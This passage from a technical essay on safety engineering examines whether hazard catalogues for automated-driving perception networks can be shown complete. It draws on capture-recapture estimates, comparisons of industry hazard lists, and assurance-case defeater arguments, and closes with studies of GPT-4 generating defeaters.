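The case for relying on saturation is probabilistic. Suppose each team has a 30 percent chance of missing a particular hazard. If four teams work independently, the chance that all four miss it is $0.3^4$, or about 0.8 percent. The argument doesn't require a model of everything that affects perception, and engineers can make the entries as specific as they want. It can also be refuted, because a fifth team may find a hazard that nobody else had listed.

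### The stopping rule in interview research

The idea comes from sociology, where Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss described it in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967). Suppose a researcher wants to know why drivers switch off a lane-keeping assistant. She interviews drivers, sorts their answers into themes, and stops when new interviews no longer add a theme. Glaser and Strauss wanted researchers to seek out very different groups before stopping, so that the themes would not just reflect one kind of person.

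Under the rule, the researcher can conclude that more interviews with similar drivers and similar questions would probably add little, but not that no driver has another reason. If one driver in 50 has an unusual reason, the chance that it never comes up in 20 interviews is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67 percent. Missing such a reason may not matter to her, since she wants a theory that explains what drivers generally do. It matters a great deal to a safety engineer, because an unusual case may kill somebody.

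The same limits apply to a hazard list. A company that questions its perception engineers until they run out of ideas has a list of the hazards those engineers can think of, and its accident investigators may think of others.

### Estimating what two lists have missed

Saturation is either reached or not, but the overlap between lists can also be used to estimate the total number of hazards. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a second catch contains half of the marked fish, it probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

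*Capture-recapture* applies this reasoning to lists. If two lists have $n_1$ and $n_2$ entries and share $m$ of them, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose one team lists 20 hazards and another lists 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 25 entries are probably about half of all the hazards, for a total of about 50. The two lists together contain 35 different hazards, so about 15 are missing from both.

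Now suppose the second team had seen the first list and borrowed from it. Its list still has 25 entries, but 18 of them also appear on the first list.

| | Teams work independently | Second team borrows |
|---|---|---|
| First list | 20 | 20 |
| Second list | 25 | 25 |
| Shared entries | 10 | 18 |
| Different hazards found | 35 | 27 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 27.8 |
| Apparently missing | 15 | 0.8 |

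The lists now look nearly complete, although the teams have found eight fewer hazards between them. If the true total is 50, they have missed 23.

The size of this error has a simple formula. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the fractions of all $N$ hazards that the two teams find. Independent teams would have about $N p_1 p_2$ entries in common. If they have $c$ times as many, the estimate is $N/c$ instead of $N$. In the example, independent teams would have 10 entries in common and the borrowing produced 18, so $c$ is 1.8 and the estimate is $50/1.8$, or 27.8. The teams can't calculate $c$ from the two lists alone, because that requires knowing $N$, the number they were trying to estimate.

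Even when two teams don't copy or speak to each other, $c$ can exceed 1 because some hazards are obvious to both. Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, give the example of a list of 30 hazards and another of 20, all of which are also on the first. The estimated total is 30. The first team may have found everything, or the second may have made a cursory search and found only the easy hazards, which the first team was bound to find as well.

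### Chao's lower bound for several lists

With more than two lists, engineers can allow for differences in difficulty. The statistician Anne Chao published an estimator in 1987 that uses the entries found only once or twice. Let $t$ be the number of lists, $f_1$ the number of hazards that appear on exactly one of them, and $f_2$ the number that appear on exactly two. The number of hazards that appear on none, $f_0$, is then at least about

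$$\frac{t-1}{t}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

The teams nearly missed the hazards that appear on only one list, so a large number of these suggests that the teams missed others entirely. If five lists contain 12 hazards that appear once and 9 that appear twice, the lower bound on the number of missing hazards is $0.8 \times 144/18$, or about 6.

To see why this is a lower bound, give each hazard $i$ its own probability $p_i$ of appearing on any one list, and assume that the lists are otherwise independent. The expected counts are

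$$E f_0 = \sum_i (1-p_i)^t,\qquad E f_1 = t\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{t-1},\qquad E f_2 = \tfrac{t(t-1)}{2}\sum_i p_i^2(1-p_i)^{t-2}.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of the middle sum is at most the product of the other two sums. Rearranging gives

$$E f_0 \;\ge\; \frac{t-1}{t}\cdot\frac{(E f_1)^2}{2\,E f_2},$$

with equality when all hazards are equally hard to find.

When hazards differ greatly in difficulty, the bound can be far below the truth. For example, if there are 30 easy hazards, each with an 80 percent chance of appearing on any given list, and 20 hard ones, each with a 1 percent chance, five lists would on average contain about 31 of the 50. Putting the expected counts into the formula gives a bound of about 0.3 missing hazards, when about 19 are actually missing. The five teams would see almost perfect saturation because the hard hazards would rarely appear on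 any list.

A low value of Chao's bound is therefore weak evidence of completeness. A high value is more informative because it is a reason to continue the search, but this inference assumes that the lists are independent. If the teams specialise, so that one looks only at weather and another only at road users, few hazards appear on two lists and the "lower" bound can exceed the true number.

### Tests where the answer is known

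Software engineers have tested these estimators on documents with a known number of defects. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) used data from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in which software professionals individually searched requirements documents for errors. Each of the eight document versions had 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight readers. Briand and colleagues recombined the readers' results to simulate inspections by any two of them, any three, and so on, and compared each estimate with the known total.

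They considered a median error above 20 percent too large to be practical, and they also ruled out estimators that occasionally gave extreme results. By these standards, none of the six estimators was good enough with two or three inspectors. The jackknife, which was relatively steady, had a median error of −27 percent with three inspectors. The same group had already reported the problem with fewer than four inspectors in Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. For four or more inspectors, they recommend the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

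Chao's estimators had smaller median errors but sometimes made very large errors. With three inspectors, the largest estimate in the study was 15 times the actual number of defects. Chao's inequality holds for expected counts, and in a small sample $f_2$ can by chance be very low, which makes the estimate very high.

The estimates were generally too low, even though these inspectors had neither collaborated nor specialised in particular types of defect, so copying can't explain the shortfall. Differences in how hard the defects were to find are a more likely cause, since the models that allow for them generally did better once there were at least four inspectors. The conditions were also easier than those of a hazard search. The documents did not change during inspection, whereas the contents of a road do. Two people checked the inspectors' reports so that different descriptions of one defect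 would not count twice, and matching the entries of two hazard lists is harder.

### Two hazard logs for the same equipment

Caseley, Guerra and Froome tried the two-list formula on real hazards. Britain's Ministry of Defence had hired two contractors to compete for a contract for equipment carried on a land vehicle. Both worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and each kept a hazard log. An independent safety auditor compared the logs halfway through the assessment phase, and a different auditor, who had not seen the first comparison, compared them again at the end.

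| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Shared hazards | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

The midpoint figures exclude some optional features that the customer later abandoned. By the end, the estimated number of hazards missing from the combined logs was less than one, and each contractor had found an estimated 85 to 87.5 percent of the total. Caseley and colleagues call the results very encouraging and suggest that the process had matured.

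The number of different hazards fell by ten, whereas it would have risen if the contractors had been gradually uncovering a fixed set of 67 or 68. Some entries must have disappeared, been merged or been paired with a match that the first auditor missed. The rise in agreement may partly reflect real progress, but it could also come from changes in the designs or in how the auditors paired the entries.

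Pairing the entries took judgement. One contractor wrote "exposure to excessive noise" and the other "high audible noise level", and the auditor had to decide whether these were one hazard, since the second could also cover the danger that an enemy hears the vehicle. In another case, one contractor had three entries, for stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, where the other had only "human error". Counting this as one match gives a different estimate from counting it as three.

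The contractors also did not always understand a shared entry in the same way. They gave different severity ratings to 12 of the 35 shared hazards, and for two of these the ratings were three grades apart, the difference between negligible and catastrophic. The differences often had a reasonable explanation, such as a design that used more toxic materials.

Caseley and colleagues say that the two teams' common requirements, common standard, and similar skill and effort add to confidence in the comparison. These similarities make the comparison fair, but they also make it more likely that both teams overlooked the same hazards, which the formula assumes does not happen. Both teams had used HAZOP, the guide-word method, along with checklists and experience from similar projects. The estimate of 46.9 is best taken as the number of hazards that teams of this kind would eventually list.

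### Measuring lists against an outside standard

Comparing a list with an external record does not require independent teams. *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* (2006) examined method statements, which describe how a contractor will carry out a job, on three British projects. It compared the hazards identified in each statement with those that should have been identified according to current knowledge. The highest identification levels were 89.9 percent on a nuclear project, 72.8 percent on a railway project, and 66.5 percent on a project that combined railway work and general construction. At most 6.7 percent of the method statements identified every hazard they should have.

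These omitted hazards all came from a very old industry, and somebody already knew about each of them. The study therefore gives a reason to consult other lists, since much of what one document lacks may be common knowledge elsewhere. It can't show how many hazards nobody has identified yet, so the percentages are optimistic measures of completeness, even for the nuclear project.

Accident reports are a more independent standard. Caseley and colleagues summarise experiments in which Suokas compared several methods of finding hazards. HAZOP found 89 percent of the hazards that turned up in the experiment and were of a type it was designed to find, but only 71 percent of those in accident reports. The two percentages have different denominators, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if analysts tended to miss the same hazards. Accident reports are incomplete too, because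 some hazards may never cause an accident during a system's life.

### Do the perception catalogues agree independently?

At first sight, the published lists of what can go wrong with neural networks agree well. They include the Bosch catalogues and two lists from other companies. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), of Volkswagen and the car-parts maker Valeo, list five insufficiencies for which they claim "comprehensive coverage". In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), at Siemens, compile 24 "AI hazards", meaning root causes of risk in many kinds of AI system, from the literature. The table matches the entries by their descriptions, starting from the nine concerns that Willers and colleagues listed at Bosch in 2020.

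| Bosch, 2020 | Valeo and Volkswagen, 2020 | Siemens, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Data a poor approximation of the real world | Lack of generalization | Inadequate specification of ODD; insufficient data representation |
| Distributional shift over time | Lack of generalization | Data drift; concept drift |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Lack of generalization | Unreliability in corner cases |
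| Incomprehensible behaviour | Lack of explainability | Lack of explainability |
| Unreliable confidence information | Lack of plausibility (in part) | Uncertainty concerns |
| Brittleness | Lack of robustness | Lack of robustness |
| Inadequate separation of test and training data | None | Inappropriate data splitting |
| Dependence on labelling quality | None | Incorrect data labels |
| Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics | None | Inadequate planning of performance requirements |
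| None | Lack of efficiency | Missing hardware requirements (in part) |

The Siemens list has a counterpart for all nine Bosch concerns, but the two lists are not independent. Schnitzer and colleagues, in their later work on the driverless train, describe the Siemens list as an expansion of the Bosch one, and its table of sources cites the Bosch paper for eight of the 24 entries. The overlap shows that the Siemens team read the Bosch paper and agreed with it. Pavlitska and colleagues adopted their five limitations from Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, so their list adds no independent evidence that these five are the right ones.

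The two lists from 2020 are the most likely to be independent. They appeared within weeks of each other, and Sämann and colleagues do not mention the Bosch list in their review of earlier work. If the three Bosch concerns that correspond to "lack of generalization" count as one, the Bosch list has seven entries and the other has five. They share four, counting the partial match on plausibility. The estimated total is $7 \times 5/4 = 8.75$, and the two lists together contain eight, so less than one entry appears to be missing.

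That result depends on counting plausibility and confidence as the same entry. Sämann and colleagues include overconfident predictions under "lack of plausibility", but they also include pedestrians of impossible size or in impossible places, which the Bosch entry does not mention. If the two entries are counted separately, the lists share three entries, the estimated total is 11.7, and nearly three entries appear to be missing. With only two lists and so few entries, neither estimate is reliable.

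The gaps in the table are also less clear than they look. Sämann and colleagues discuss data sets, training and evaluation metrics but leave them off their list of insufficiencies, because they treat data sets and training as things that make insufficiencies worse and metrics as ways to measure progress. "Lack of efficiency" is a better example of one group noticing what another had left out. A network that reports a pedestrian too late can be as dangerous as one that misses her, and none of the nine Bosch concerns of 2020 was about speed. Abrecht and colleagues discuss late predictions in the 2024 revision and cite Sämann and colleagues, but they put the topic under performance evaluation and do not give it its own entry.

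### New hazards or finer division?

The Bosch list grew from nine entries to fourteen in four years, but only two of the five additional entries widen it. One is about the training process, and the other is about mismatches between intention, specification and implementation. The remaining three divide the old concern about data more finely, and anything that falls under them would arguably have fallen under the old entry too, so the list may be closer to saturation than its growth suggests.

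The list grew partly because Abrecht and colleagues drew its boundary differently, and neither addition came from discovering a new physical effect. After feedback from engineers, they chose to include the training process. They also acknowledge that one could treat intention and specification as matters for systems and safety engineering, outside the scope of the network.

The number of entries can therefore rise without any new hazard, or stay the same while knowledge grows. Abrecht and colleagues listed two kinds of distributional shift separately, one caused by changes in the world and the other by differences in how people collect and process data, because engineers can't control the first. A team that preferred broad entries would have merged them. If its entries were broad enough, its list would seem saturated almost from the start, since every new problem would fit under an old heading.

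One encouraging piece of evidence is that two lists separately gained entries on building the model. The Siemens list of 2023 already had entries for poor model design choices and for over- and underfitting. The Bosch authors added their own entry a year later and attribute their changes to feedback from engineers. If they did arrive at it independently, this is a genuine recapture, and also evidence that the 2020 list lacked something that at least two groups of specialists considered important.

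Data poisoning, in which an attacker adds manipulated examples to the training set so that the network learns to misbehave, is a harder case. The Siemens list has a dedicated entry for it, but neither Bosch list does. Pavlitska and colleagues include such an attack in their security analysis, under lack of robustness. Depending on how broadly one reads the Bosch lists, they either omit data poisoning or cover it with a more general entry, perhaps the one on labels or biases.

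### Shared training and shared blind spots

Even authors who have never read each other's lists may have taken similar courses, used the same public datasets and read the same papers on adversarial examples. Their lists would then agree partly because of their shared education.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, shows how this can happen. The researchers derived their list from the European Union's AI Act instead of from engineering papers. They split the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements, and four people independently judged which of these addressed a risk specific to AI, which led to a list of 40 risk sources.

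The four raters agreed fairly well about which requirements concerned AI risks, scoring 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But they had first practised on 21 of the requirements and revised their instructions until their agreement reached that level. All four also had backgrounds in AI engineering or research and belonged to the same institution. According to the study, agreement in such a group shows that people can apply the instructions consistently, not that their judgements are correct. It recommends repeating the exercise with lawyers and specialists from other fields.

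The legal starting point produced different entries. The list includes automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and neither Bosch list does. Schnitzer and colleagues note that the requirements do not explicitly address distribution shift, which is on both Bosch lists. These differences are hard to interpret as gaps, because the Bosch lists concern perception networks while the AI Act covers many kinds of system and the people who oversee them. Schnitzer and colleagues leave a formal comparison with other catalogues to future work, arguing that the choice of catalogue and the level of detail for matching entries would have been arbitrary without a list like theirs to start from.

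Larger collections provide some measurements of overlap, but only for broad categories. *The AI risk repository* (2024) brings together documents that classify the risks of AI and sorts their contents into seven domains, such as misinformation, privacy and security, and system safety, failures and limitations. The average document covers 67 percent of the domains, though some cover all seven and others only one or two.

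This is good evidence against relying on a single document, since a typical one leaves out whole areas. It provides little evidence about the perception catalogues, because a document counts as covering the domain of system safety if it discusses risks of that kind, whether or not it mentions poor labels or unfamiliar road signs. The figure also cannot show what all the documents missed, because the domains sort risks that at least one document describes.

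### Choosing teams that differ

Supporters of saturation can accept this and reply that dependence is a reason to choose the teams more carefully. One team could work from guide words, another from accident reports, and a third from recordings of the network's errors. The teams could include road-safety researchers, police officers and people who use wheelchairs, as well as engineers. A hazard would then be missing from every list only if several quite different kinds of search had failed to find it.

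Suokas's experiments support this advice. Some hazards were hard to find with certain techniques, and in one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest. The Siemens list of 2023 also drew on several industries and on developers, users, standards bodies and civil society, but Schnitzer and colleagues call it preliminary. Because they shaped the first version around one industrial application, it deals mainly with neural networks.

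Using different kinds of teams improves the search but can make the estimated total less reliable. In the formula for two lists, it may lower $c$ from 1.8 to 1, which would remove the error, or to well below 1. If the guide-word team and the accident team each have 25 entries and share only two, the estimated total is 312. Hundreds of hazards may be missing, or the teams may merely have been looking for different things. Engineers who deliberately use different teams should pay more attention to which entries each team adds than to the estimated total.

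The teams' lists will be partly dependent even if their backgrounds differ, because they all work at the same time. Before electric scooters appeared on the streets, a police officer and a neural-network specialist would both probably have left them out. Agreement between lists from 2020 is therefore weak evidence that they cover the hazards on the roads of 2026.

A project can still test its claim of saturation fairly, but it would have to fix its rules for matching entries in advance and have a new team search without seeing the existing catalogue, much as the Ministry of Defence kept the first auditor's results from the second. If this team works from recorded failures instead of the published lists and finds nothing new, the project has some reason to think similar searches would add little at the same level of detail. Any new entry would give the project a specific gap to investigate.

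## Completeness as a claim whose known doubts have been answered

A grid with no empty cells and a blind search that finds nothing new are reasons to believe a hazard catalogue is complete, but neither proves it. Engineers can therefore treat completeness as a *defeasible* claim, one that is reasonable on present evidence but that new information could overturn. They then look for *defeaters*, specific reasons to doubt the claim, and try to remove them one by one.

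People come to trust many other claims this way. A doctor usually supports a diagnosis by ruling out the other illnesses that would explain the symptoms, rather than by proving it, and she changes her mind if a new symptom doesn't fit. Engineers who do the same need good answers to the doubts that they and their critics can state, not a full description of everything that affects perception. They can also combine different kinds of evidence. A closed grid addresses the doubt that analysts skipped a combination, and an independent list addresses the doubt that one team's habits shaped the catalogue. If a gap turns up later, the record of doubts and answers helps the engineers find the part of their reasoning that failed.

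### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, write a defeasible inference in this form:

$$\text{if } E \text{ then (usually) } C, \text{ unless } R, S, T, \ldots$$

$E$ is the evidence, $C$ is the claim, and the letters after "unless" are the defeaters. The dots at the end are essential because nobody ever knows the whole list of exceptions.

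Their example comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin: Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen. A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the claim itself, for instance by showing that Harry has renounced his citizenship. An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for instance by suggesting that Harry was born in London. The argument then fails, although he may well be British. An *undercutting* defeater casts doubt on the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. If both of Harry's parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda, his birth there did not make him British, although he could have become a citizen later.

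Only a rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false. For a catalogue, a rebutting defeater is a relevant concern that no entry covers. The other two kinds leave open whether anything is missing, but they remove a reason to think the catalogue is complete.

### A separate argument about confidence

A safety case built on a catalogue contains a step from "we have dealt with every listed concern" to "we have dealt with every relevant concern". In 2011, Hawkins and colleagues proposed that engineers keep their doubts about such steps out of the main argument. As Goodenough and colleagues describe the proposal, the *safety argument* connects the evidence to the claim that the system is safe, and a *confidence argument* gives the reasons to believe the safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues thought that mixing the two tended to produce long, rambling documents in which readers lost sight of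 the structure.

In their scheme, engineers mark points in the safety argument, which may be inferences, evidence or background information. Each point gets its own confidence argument, which shows that the point has credible support, that the engineers have identified the weaknesses in this support, and that the remaining weaknesses are acceptable. A very large safety case may have too many points to treat in full, so the engineers have to start with the riskiest. The completeness of the catalogue would be one of these.

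### Counting the doubts that remain

Goodenough and colleagues base their confidence arguments on *eliminative induction*, an idea that goes back to Francis Bacon, which holds that a claim is justified only to the extent that people have eliminated the reasons for doubting it. If engineers have identified $n$ reasons for doubt and eliminated $i$ of them, the claim has a *Baconian probability* of $i$ out of $n$. This is not a probability in the usual sense, and it does not reduce like a fraction, because two out of four leaves two doubts and one out of two leaves only one.

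They illustrate the count with a small program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an "egregious" error, defined as one that makes every run through the block fail. The only evidence is one successful test, which runs through three of the blocks.

| Kind of defeater | Reasons for doubt | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | Any of the four blocks may contain such an error | 3 of 4 |
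| Undercutting | The rule linking successful runs to the absence of errors may be invalid | 1 of 1 |
| Undermining | The tester may have misjudged the result, tested another version, or been wrong about which blocks ran | 0 of 3 |
| All | | 4 of 8 |

An ordinary probability would make the test seem to achieve little. If one block in a thousand contains an egregious error, the chance that the program has none is 99.6 percent before the test and only 99.9 percent after it. Goodenough and colleagues prefer the count because it shows what the test achieved and what is left to do.

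However, the count depends on how engineers structure the argument. The same program has two paths from start to finish, and the test follows one of them. If the engineers argue over paths instead of blocks, the score for rebutting defeaters is 1 of 2 instead of 3 of 4, although the evidence is identical. Goodenough and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores between arguments. They also acknowledge that a simple count gives likely and unlikely doubts equal weight. A team could also raise its score by splitting one answered doubt into five.

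Splitting answered doubts does not change the number of doubts that remain, which is the number that matters most in *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013). In its example, the argument is that the design of a medical device's keypad will not cause entry errors, because the designers have dealt with three possible faults: users may press two keys at once, users may misread the markings, or one press may register twice. The undercutting defeater is that the designers may have missed a relevant fault, and a hazard catalogue faces the same doubt. *Eliminative Induction* states this doubt but develops only the branch about misread markings, where it eliminates four of six defeaters. The two left open are that the people who tried the keypad were unusual and that they used it in unusual conditions.

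### Keeping the case open

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets a stricter standard, called *indefeasibility*. Engineers must have dealt with every doubt they have identified and be confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts may remain if the engineers have examined them and consciously decided to accept them. The standard is not met if there may be doubts that nobody has noticed.

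Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step of reasoning to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. An argument over a catalogue then looks like this:

$$\text{every entry is dealt with} \;\wedge\; \text{the entries cover every relevant concern} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every relevant concern is dealt with}$$

The second premise is a *side claim*. Many safety cases leave such premises unstated. Once engineers write one down, they have to support it with separate evidence, and reviewers have a specific claim to challenge.

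*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) illustrates an attack on a completeness claim with the example of a newly installed electric light. The argument is that the light is fine because the bulb, switch and wiring are fine, with the side claim that nothing else needs checking. A critic can raise the doubt that some cases have been overlooked without having to identify them. Until someone investigates, the side claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the argument, count as *unsupported*, and the case is *open*. In this example, the investigation finds that the argument overlooked the possibility that parts working today could fail soon. The remedy is to revise the case to cover future failures too.

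Under these rules, a claim keeps its support only if the doubt about it turns out to be false. If the doubt is true or uninvestigated, the claim becomes unsupported, but it does not usually become false, because a good objection to an argument does not refute its conclusion.

Doubts can be mistaken too. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, repeats a well-known example from philosophy. We see Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to us, his mother says that Tom is away and that his identical twin is in the library. Her statement would defeat our belief that Tom stole the book, but she has dementia and Tom has no brother. Engineers therefore have to investigate defeaters as well, and a safety case may contain defeaters of defeaters.

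A case closes when its authors have either refuted each doubt or accepted it as residual and given reasons why the risk is tolerable. The rules treat both kinds of doubt as false, so two closed cases can differ greatly, and a reviewer has to read the reasons to find out how many doubts the authors refuted and how many they accepted.

### Doubting a detector's catalogue

Suppose a team has a catalogue of 40 concerns for the camera-based detector that finds pedestrians and stop signs for its car. The team wants to claim that *this catalogue covers every relevant concern for this detector*, and it defines its terms in advance. A concern is relevant if it can make the detector miss a pedestrian or a stop sign in the operating domain. The catalogue covers a concern, in the stricter sense, if the tests in its entry would expose the miss.

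The team's evidence is that its analysts have filled in every cell of a grid that crosses guide words with properties of the scene and the network, and that three independent reviewers have found nothing to add. The inference rule is that a catalogue with this much support covers every relevant concern.

An incident that fits no entry rebuts the claim that the catalogue is complete. Suppose that on a test drive, the detector misses a man carrying a large mirror across the road. The mirror hides most of his body and reflects the empty street. The catalogue has an entry for partly hidden pedestrians, but its tests hide people behind hedges and parked vans, and the detector passes all of those tests. By the team's definition, no entry covers the incident, so the claim is false.

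The team can remove this defeater by showing that the detector was not at fault, for example if the recording shows that it found the man and the tracking software then lost him. Otherwise the team has to add an entry on reflective objects to the catalogue, with tests that reproduce the miss. People who did not write the catalogue could then sort all the other recorded misses under its entries. They would still know nothing about unrecorded misses, and there may be many, because a detector keeps no record of the pedestrians it fails to detect.

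One undercutting doubt is that the scheme omits sensor ageing. The grid has parameters for the scene and the network but none for changes in the camera. Over the years, lens coatings wear, pixels fail and heat can shift the focus. Even if the analysts answered every cell correctly and the reviewers were careful, the catalogue could still lack a concern about old cameras. This doubt doesn't show that the detector performs worse with old cameras.

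To find out, the team could fit the detector with cameras from cars that have driven long distances. If the detector misses no more than it does with new cameras, the team has good evidence that ageing doesn't matter. If it misses more, the team adds the camera's age to the grid and works through the new cells. The team could also limit the claim to cameras less than three years old and replace them on schedule. Some doubt would remain about climates that the sample did not include. The discovery also raises the more general doubt that the grid lacks other parameters.

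The three reviewers all worked from the same published catalogue, which undermines the argument for completeness because it assumed they were independent. They may still be right that nothing is missing. Notes showing that they had read different sources would have removed the doubt. The notes show a shared source instead, so the team needs new evidence, such as a review by someone who works from accident reports and has not seen the catalogue. Even that reviewer may share some blind spots with the others because of similar training.

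Suppose the team adds the entry on reflective objects, tests the old cameras and commissions the new review. It has answered three specific doubts but found three broader ones, about unrecorded misses, other missing parameters and shared training, so the case's Baconian score is 3 out of 6. Under Assurance 2.0, the case stays open until the team refutes the broader doubts or explains why it accepts them.

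The team could find reasons for accepting some of these doubts. It might accept the doubt about unrecorded misses if a laser sensor on the same drives had detected few pedestrians that the camera missed. Missing parameters are harder to deal with. The team could say that outsiders had looked for other parameters and found none, but this would show only what those outsiders could think of.

### A list of doubts can be incomplete too

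To know that it has answered every serious doubt, the team would need a complete list of doubts. But it began looking for doubts because it could not show that its list of hazards was complete. It could write another confidence argument to show that the list of doubts has no gaps, but that argument would raise new doubts, and so on without end.

Every relevant concern missing from the catalogue is a rebutting defeater for the claim that the catalogue is complete, so a list of all the rebutting defeaters would also be a list of the missing concerns. A team that could write this list could complete the catalogue by adding everything on it.

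Supporters of these methods concede that engineers may not find every defeater. In a footnote to their 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues compare defeaters to hazards and say that engineers will never identify all of either, since the environment may change and people may use a system in ways nobody imagined. They settle for identifying as many as is reasonable and practicable. Bloomfield and colleagues also compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis and leave methods for a systematic search to a separate document. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* states that methods such as eliminative argumentation do not guarantee that engineers will identify all relevant defeaters.

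One reply, from Goodenough and colleagues, is that in practice engineers stop the regress when a claim is obvious enough that no further doubt about it is credible. They add that every safety case is open to revision, and that their approach only makes this explicit. That is fair, but the engineers judge what is credible, and they may dismiss the mirror as too far-fetched until they see it.

A better reply is that undercutting and undermining defeaters often concern how the team made its catalogue, so people can find them without knowing what is missing. A reviewer who has never thought of a man with a mirror can still notice that three colleagues relied on one source. A team uses only a few schemes, sources and people, and it can keep records of all of them, whereas a street can look different in endless ways. The list of doubts may therefore be much easier to search than the list of hazards,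 even if it is never complete. This does not apply to every doubt, since somebody has to think of sensor ageing to notice that the grid omits it.

Written doubts are also public, so people outside the team can check the answers and add objections. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording doubts, based on 16 criteria drawn from 46 papers. A card records who raised a doubt and how, why the team acted on it or dismissed it, what risk remains, and what should prompt the team to reconsider it. In the example, the card on sensor ageing could list any change of camera supplier as a reason to reopen the question. Gohar and colleagues want teams to keep rejected doubts too, because an auditor can learn as much from them as from accepted ones. They tried the cards in two case studies and leave user studies to future work, so it is not yet clear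 how much the cards help reviewers.

Rushby replies that the people who sign the case have to take responsibility. Saying only that the evidence "strongly suggests" completeness allows for exceptions without anyone having to name them. If an author states completeness as a premise, they have to defend it with evidence about how the team searched for hazards, how carefully it did so and how well the method has worked before. Rushby admits that nobody can be sure of having found every necessary assumption, but he argues that making the premise explicit alerts reviewers and raises the standard of justification.

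Answering known doubts works best where a method has a long record. Rushby reports that no civil aircraft has had a catastrophic failure attributed to software that met the most demanding level of the aviation standard DO-178. Catalogues for neural networks have no comparable record. Rushby also says that assurance depends on considering every contingency, which requires that people can know and enumerate the possibilities. He says self-driving cars, learned software and busy freeways challenge this requirement, and he suggests gathering and evaluating some of the evidence while the system is running.

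Recording and answering doubts is therefore good practice, but a catalogue with no open doubts may still be incomplete. A team that thinks of three doubts and answers them all has a better record than a team that thinks of ten and answers eight, although the second team probably knows more about its catalogue. The value of a clean record depends on how hard people looked for doubts and how good they are at finding them.

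### How well people and language models find defeaters

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) describes the human search as unstructured. It relies on the judgement and creativity of safety analysts, who are prone to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports their existing beliefs. Some organisations do one round, while others return repeatedly to the riskiest areas.

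Gohar and colleagues sorted published defeaters into seven broad categories to give analysts a checklist. One category covers flaws in the evidence, such as a model of wind conditions whose training data left out the wind patterns around tall buildings. A perception team could easily adapt that entry. But few safety cases are public, and the taxonomy is based on six safety arguments from ten papers. Gohar and colleagues warn that drawing on existing literature may reinforce known patterns and lead people to overlook new risks, so the checklist is most useful for doubts that have come up before.

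Language models can produce doubts much faster than people can. In 2024, Viger and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 172 doubts, called defeaters, for two real safety arguments, one about a car's adaptive cruise control and one about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Other researchers tried GPT-4 Turbo the same year. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) credit GPT-4 Turbo with producing domain-specific doubts, such as software bugs and environmental risks.

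The evidence that such doubts are useful was still thin a year later. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on language models and assurance arguments, six of which proposed using the models to generate defeaters. In one experiment, researchers asked a model for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider, and it fully identified more than half of the defeaters on a list people had written. Graydon and Lehman object that such examples were published before the models' training ended, so a model may have reproduced them. They also consider the examples small and academic compared with real safety arguments. They conclude that the studies had not shown the models were effective.

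Matching a human list is also the wrong test for completeness, because a team that already has a list of doubts wants to know what is missing from it. In an experiment of this kind, a good doubt that no person had thought of would not count as a match.

Rohlinger and colleagues looked at quality instead, using the 172 defeaters from GPT-4. Two reviewers had rated how well each one stated what was wrong, where in the argument the problem lay, and why it mattered. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 0 again means no better than chance. They agreed on 42 of the 75 reasons given in the cruise-control defeaters, or 56 percent. Chance alone would have produced 57 percent, because both reviewers gave most of the reasons the top mark. The low kappa scores mean that a team can't rely on one expert's opinion to sort good doubts from mediocre ones, but they don't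 mean that GPT-4's doubts were bad. The ratings also concerned how specific and reasonable a doubt was, not whether the system really had the flaw.

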